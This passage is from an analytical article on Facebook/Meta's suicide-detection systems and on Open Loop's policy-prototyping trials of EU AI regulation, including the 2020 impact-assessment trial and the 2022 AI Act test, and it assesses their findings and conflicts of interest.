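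The comparison is inexact because people who post on Facebook, unlike people on a bridge, have often chosen to tell someone about their distress and may want an answer. But they have usually chosen to tell their friends, not Facebook's reviewers. Halsband and Heinrichs also reject Zuckerberg's appeal to friendship, because millions of users who have never met do not owe one another what friends do.

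Halsband and Heinrichs still conclude that such systems can be justified, provided that independent experts can test how well the algorithm works, including for minorities, and that reviewers are bound by confidentiality. The company would not have to publish everything, since it could give access to a public authority, as drug makers do when they seek approval for a medicine. That would largely address Davis's worry about people gaming the system. Halsband and Heinrichs also criticise governments, and consider it unacceptable for the EU to keep such tools out without creating the conditions for them to operate.

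*Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* proposes a less intrusive design that would alert users directly and share their data only if they have opted in. Relying on friends to respond is not necessarily safer. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released an app that scanned Twitter and alerted other users to worrying posts. It closed within two weeks over legal and privacy concerns, according to Broer's *Technology for Our Future?* (2020).

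### What Meta does now

In September 2021 Facebook added a notice to its 2018 descriptions of the system that they might be out of date. Meta's current description, *Suicide prevention*, is much less detailed. Meta still uses machine learning to find worrying posts and live videos on Facebook and Instagram "in many countries", which it does not list. Software still ranks reports, and reviewers still decide whether to contact emergency services. Meta writes that these actions "have saved lives" but gives no figures.

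Meta has also extended detection to new settings. Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta trains its AI chatbots to recognise when a user may be considering suicide and direct them to a helpline. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that it has built a separate system to find worrying conversations between teenagers and its AI. A person checks each flagged chat before an alert goes to a parent. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent", accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases.

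Like Meta, other companies often reveal little about how well such systems work. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) found that nearly all the AI companies it compared had public policies on users who mention suicide or self-harm, but that they were less consistent in documenting how they detect such users and measure success.

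## Testing AI rules with companies through Open Loop

Lawmakers seldom learn whether a rule is clear and workable until people have to obey it. At Facebook, Andrade also worked on this problem through policy prototyping, in which a team writes a draft rule with guidance, companies try applying it, and the team revises it based on the results. He founded Open Loop to run such trials.

Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) argue in *AI Impact Assessment* that a law is a means to an end, so it fails if it does not change behaviour as its makers intended. They say legislators debate proposals at length but rarely test them, so a bad rule can waste money, hold back useful products or harm people's rights. Product designers avoid similar mistakes by giving users a cheap early version and watching where they struggle. Andrade and Kontschieder think testing rules this way suits AI especially well, because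 the technology changes faster than legislation.

The EU already consults companies before it passes major laws, and it also publishes impact assessments. In 2013, Andrade wanted these assessments to be based more closely on people's actual behaviour. The best argument for his side is that people discover what they have misunderstood about a text when they try to follow it, whereas those who only comment on it can report only what they think it means.

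### From draft rule to report

According to Open Loop's *How we work*, the team first identifies what lawmakers want to achieve and which requirements look unclear, technically unfeasible or costly. It then assembles partners. Companies do the testing, policymakers give guidance and check the results, academics supply expertise, and consumer and civil rights groups represent the people the technology affects.

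The partners then write the prototype, usually starting from a bill or an existing guideline. They add a playbook, which uses examples to explain how to comply, and a test framework for judging whether the rule meets its goal. Companies try the rule and the playbook on their own products and report how clear the rule is, whether it works, what it costs and whether it has side effects. The team evaluates their answers and publishes a report with recommendations.

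Unlike in a regulatory sandbox, companies test the rule itself rather than a product, and nobody enforces it.

### The 2020 trial of impact assessments

The first European trial arose from a dispute between Facebook and the European Commission. In a White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed treating an AI system as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector and its use was likely to cause significant harm. Such systems would need an outside check before entering the EU market. Facebook wanted companies to assess their own systems instead, as the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. Companies would have to consult a regulator only if they could not reduce a high risk to an acceptable level.

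Facebook and the consulting firm Considerati turned this proposal into a short draft law on "automated decision impact assessments". Before using a system that was likely to pose a high risk, a company had to:

- describe the system, its data and its purpose;
- check the quality of the training data and how well they represented the people concerned;
- assess the risks to those people;
- set out its safeguards.

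An assessment was compulsory if the system might discriminate, take control away from people or make decisions on a large scale.

Ten companies took part, with products ranging from fraud detection for banks to phone calls for deaf people. They read the draft law in the first week, applied it to one of their products in the second and discussed the experience in the third. They received the playbook only in the fourth week, so that what it added could be seen separately. The playbook contained a ten-step method, a list of values that AI may affect, a classification of harms and examples of safeguards. Participants recorded their experiences in a smartphone app.

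The companies found the draft clear, but only half were confident that they could comply with it. All thought they had a basic understanding of "high risk", but during the assessment most looked for faults inside the system, such as biased data, and paid less attention to its effects on society. Most also failed to rate how serious each risk was. Open Loop attributed this partly to its own draft, which had never explicitly asked for a rating.

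The playbook helped participants notice more risks. Evo, which sells automated pricing, saw that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice. RiAtlas, which monitors patients remotely, realised that insurers could use its results to set individual terms. Rogervoice, which makes calls accessible to deaf people, recognised that its software might work less well for some ages and accents because it had less voice data for them. All the participants said they would change their assessments after reading the playbook. They most often estimated that a full assessment would take between 5 and 50 hours.

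These results are the best evidence for policy prototyping in Andrade's work. The trial revealed that companies misapplied the text, whereas a consultation would have recorded only that they found it clear. Andrade and Kontschieder concluded that the draft law on its own was "only partly successful", but Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, a summary on the programme's website, calls the results "very promising".

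Several of the recommendations follow from what happened in the testing. Lawmakers should publish guidance with the law, state which risks companies must look for, and require them to explain why their safeguards are adequate. They should also combine the new assessment with the one in the GDPR so that companies do not do the same work twice.

The main recommendation has much weaker support. Andrade and Kontschieder advised lawmakers to "focus on procedure instead of prescription", meaning that the law should require a process for finding risks rather than list high-risk sectors and uses in advance. But no company in the trial tested a rule based on such a list, so there was nothing to compare the procedure with. Some of the results even count against the recommendation. Companies that relied on their own judgement overlooked wider harms, and they noticed more of them once someone gave them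 a list.

The trial was also smaller than it sounds, because two of the ten companies took part only in the first week. The authors report what share of participants had carried out each of the ten steps before seeing the playbook. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, and some, such as 60%, are impossible with eight respondents, so probably only five companies answered.

### The 2022 test of the draft AI Act

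The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, listed high-risk uses in advance and set detailed duties for the companies behind them, rather than adopting Facebook's approach. Open Loop then began testing the proposal in partnership with Estonia's Ministry of Justice, its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority.

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) reports on the first part of this programme, which involved 62 people from 53 companies. For three weeks in June and July 2022, they read selected articles of the draft in a closed online forum, answered multiple-choice questions and discussed invented cases. They wrote 2,966 posts.

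This was a weaker test than the one in 2020. The participants mostly judged whether they could carry out the draft's duties on their own products, and did not carry them out. The exercise was therefore close to an ordinary consultation, though more detailed than usual.

Most participants found most of the provisions clear and feasible. They had more trouble with the draft's distinction between "providers", who develop AI systems, and "users", who deploy them. Of 48 who answered, 45% disagreed that the distinction was always clear. In one hypothetical case, an online retailer hires consultants to build a model for choosing job candidates. The consultants use another company's software and buy data from a marketing company. The model turns out to be biased against women. Participants held the retailer responsible most often, but many also blamed the consultants, and some blamed the marketing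 company.

Technical documentation caused problems too. Only half of the 40 respondents understood how much detail they would have to give about how they had developed their systems. One participant objected that developers could not write down all their assumptions because they make so many without noticing.

Most participants said that they would assess the risks of their systems even if the law did not require it. But they thought more about causes, such as biased data, than about what might happen to people. This focus on causes is a fairly credible finding because it matches the 2020 result and does not flatter the participants. It also does not support letting companies assess themselves.

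### One requirement: complete and error-free data

Article 10 of the draft covered the data that companies use to train and test high-risk systems. Data sets had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" and have appropriate statistical properties. Andrade and Zarra understood the article's aim as making AI accurate and robust.

Participants rated how feasible each of these demands was. They were most positive about relevance and representativeness, and they disagreed about statistical properties. They clearly considered the other two unfeasible. Evo, which had also taken part in 2020, replied that nobody will ever find a data set that is complete and free of errors. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, added that completeness depends on the setting, so a data set that is complete for one use may be unfit for another.

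The forum's moderators then presented a softer version from the European Parliament, which required data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. Some participants saw a slight improvement, while others did not know what "best" would mean in practice. The law firm TGS Baltic warned that anyone could easily disqualify a data set under such relative standards.

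Andrade and Zarra advised legislators to rephrase "free of errors" and "complete", and to provide guidance with objective measures for all the data requirements. The advice on wording was sound, since no company could meet the two demands if a court read them literally. But they probably went too far in warning that the wording would make it "de facto impossible" to provide high-risk AI in Europe, because a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the same draft, referred to data that were sufficiently free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The advice on measures was harder to follow because they proposed none.

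### Six recommendations and the law as adopted

In March 2023, Andrade, by then Director of AI Policy, and his colleague published a summary on Meta's website. Andrade and Zarra, in *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, made six recommendations:

- Define more clearly who is responsible for what among the companies that build, supply and use an AI system.
- Give more guidance on risk assessment and data quality, especially to small companies.
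- Make the data requirements realistic.
- Keep reporting simple, with clear guidance and templates.
- Adapt explanations to different audiences, and make sure that enough qualified people can oversee AI.
- Make full use of regulatory sandboxes, with legal certainty and cooperation between companies and regulators.

In their summary, Andrade and Zarra wrote that participants encouraged a "best effort" approach to data, like the Parliament's, but they did not mention that the participants had been divided over it.

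The Act adopted in 2024 follows this recommendation closely. It requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. But the Parliament's version predates the participants' comments on it, so Open Loop did not originate the change, though it may have supported it.

The Act only partly addresses responsibilities. It renames users "deployers" and requires many component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. It does not include the 2022 report's idea that companies that build a system together might become "co-providers".

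The Act also keeps the list of high-risk uses that Andrade had argued against in 2021, although a provider can sometimes show that a listed system poses no significant risk. Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and they can build on an assessment made under the GDPR. This duty resembles the one the ten companies tried out in 2020.

Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview of the whole programme, claims that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations. The Act does overlap with them, but this does not show that Open Loop influenced it, because members of the Parliament had already proposed several of the same changes, as Andrade and Zarra acknowledge in their report.

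Nobody yet knows how the data requirement in Article 10 will work in practice. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the main list of high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that the data duties have not changed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Companies told Open Loop in 2022 what they expected of Article 10, but nobody can compare those expectations with experience until the duties apply, more than five years later.

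### How far to trust the results

The companies in both tests were volunteers. In 2022, most joined after a personal invitation, and 42 of the 53 had fewer than 50 employees. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that their findings may not apply to larger companies. Participants received publicity and could attend talks by Meta's AI researchers, and some who continued to the next phase were offered advertising credits on Meta's platforms. These modest rewards may have made participants more favourable to the programme.

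The companies were also judging rules that would apply to them, which gave them a reason to call costly requirements unrealistic, and Andrade and Zarra mention this risk of bias. But not all participants had this interest. Several sold AI governance tools and could expect more customers under strict rules, and a few were law firms.

A more basic problem is that neither test measured whether a rule protected anyone. A rule can be easy for companies to follow and still do little to protect people. The 2020 trial recorded how companies carried out an assessment, but not whether their products became safer. The 2022 test recorded mostly opinions. Neither test included patients, job applicants or others whom AI systems might harm.

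Facebook, now Meta, also had a stake because it develops AI systems and stood to gain from lighter duties. It paid for a trial of its own proposal, and the report recommended that approach over the Commission's.

Open Loop did, however, publish much that critics can use. The 2021 report includes the full draft law and playbook. Both reports describe their methods and limits, and both carry a licence that lets others reuse them. Some recommendations do not obviously benefit Meta, such as the advice to give regulators enough qualified staff to check companies' documentation.

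The Estonian and Maltese partners gave the 2022 test some public standing. The report also acknowledges members of parliaments, civil society groups and academics as partners or observers. One of the academics was Giovanni Sartor, who had supervised Andrade's thesis. The partners' involvement does not mean that they endorsed the conclusions.

Independent researchers seem to have published little or nothing that evaluates Open Loop's trials. Studies of regulatory capture, in which industry influence bends policy against the public interest, are relevant but more general. In these studies, not all industry involvement counts as harmful, since regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. A trial would be more convincing if a public authority chose the participants and companies tested two competing drafts. Andrade and Kontschieder themselves wanted regulators to join later trials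 so that enforcement could be tested too.

### Other programmes and Open Loop today

In April 2023, the AI Act programme also produced a report on regulatory sandboxes that stressed clear goals, technical expertise and transparency. In Singapore, according to Meta AI, Open Loop worked with two government bodies and 12 Asia-Pacific companies to test guidance on explaining AI decisions. In Mexico, it developed a similar framework and playbook with the organisation C Minds and the Inter-American Development Bank.

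Meta continued the programme after Andrade left. In late 2023, Open Loop began work in the United States on managing the risks of generative AI. In September 2024, it began work in the United Kingdom on competition between AI developers. A programme in India on ways for companies to anonymise data followed in July 2025.

Open Loop's latest known work in Europe is a series of workshops with more than 120 experts in six cities between June and September 2025. Participants discussed how to simplify existing laws and did not try out a draft rule. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, whereas the earlier reports often named the company behind a comment. Open Loop released the resulting report around the time of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law published in November 2025.

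Open Loop's conclusions are close to Meta's own position. It called for a "paradigm shift" in how the EU governs technology and criticised "zero-risk" enforcement. A few months later, in a submission to the Commission, Meta (2026) also called for a "paradigm shift" and asked the EU to revise its main digital laws before making new ones. Meta does not appear to have closed Open Loop, but there is no clear sign of new programmes in 2026.

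Andrade still argues for policy experiments, but now puts more emphasis on sandboxes. At the Datasphere Initiative, he also hopes to use sandboxes to scale up cross-border data-sharing arrangements. If a regulator ran these experiments, they would depend less on a company with an interest in the result.
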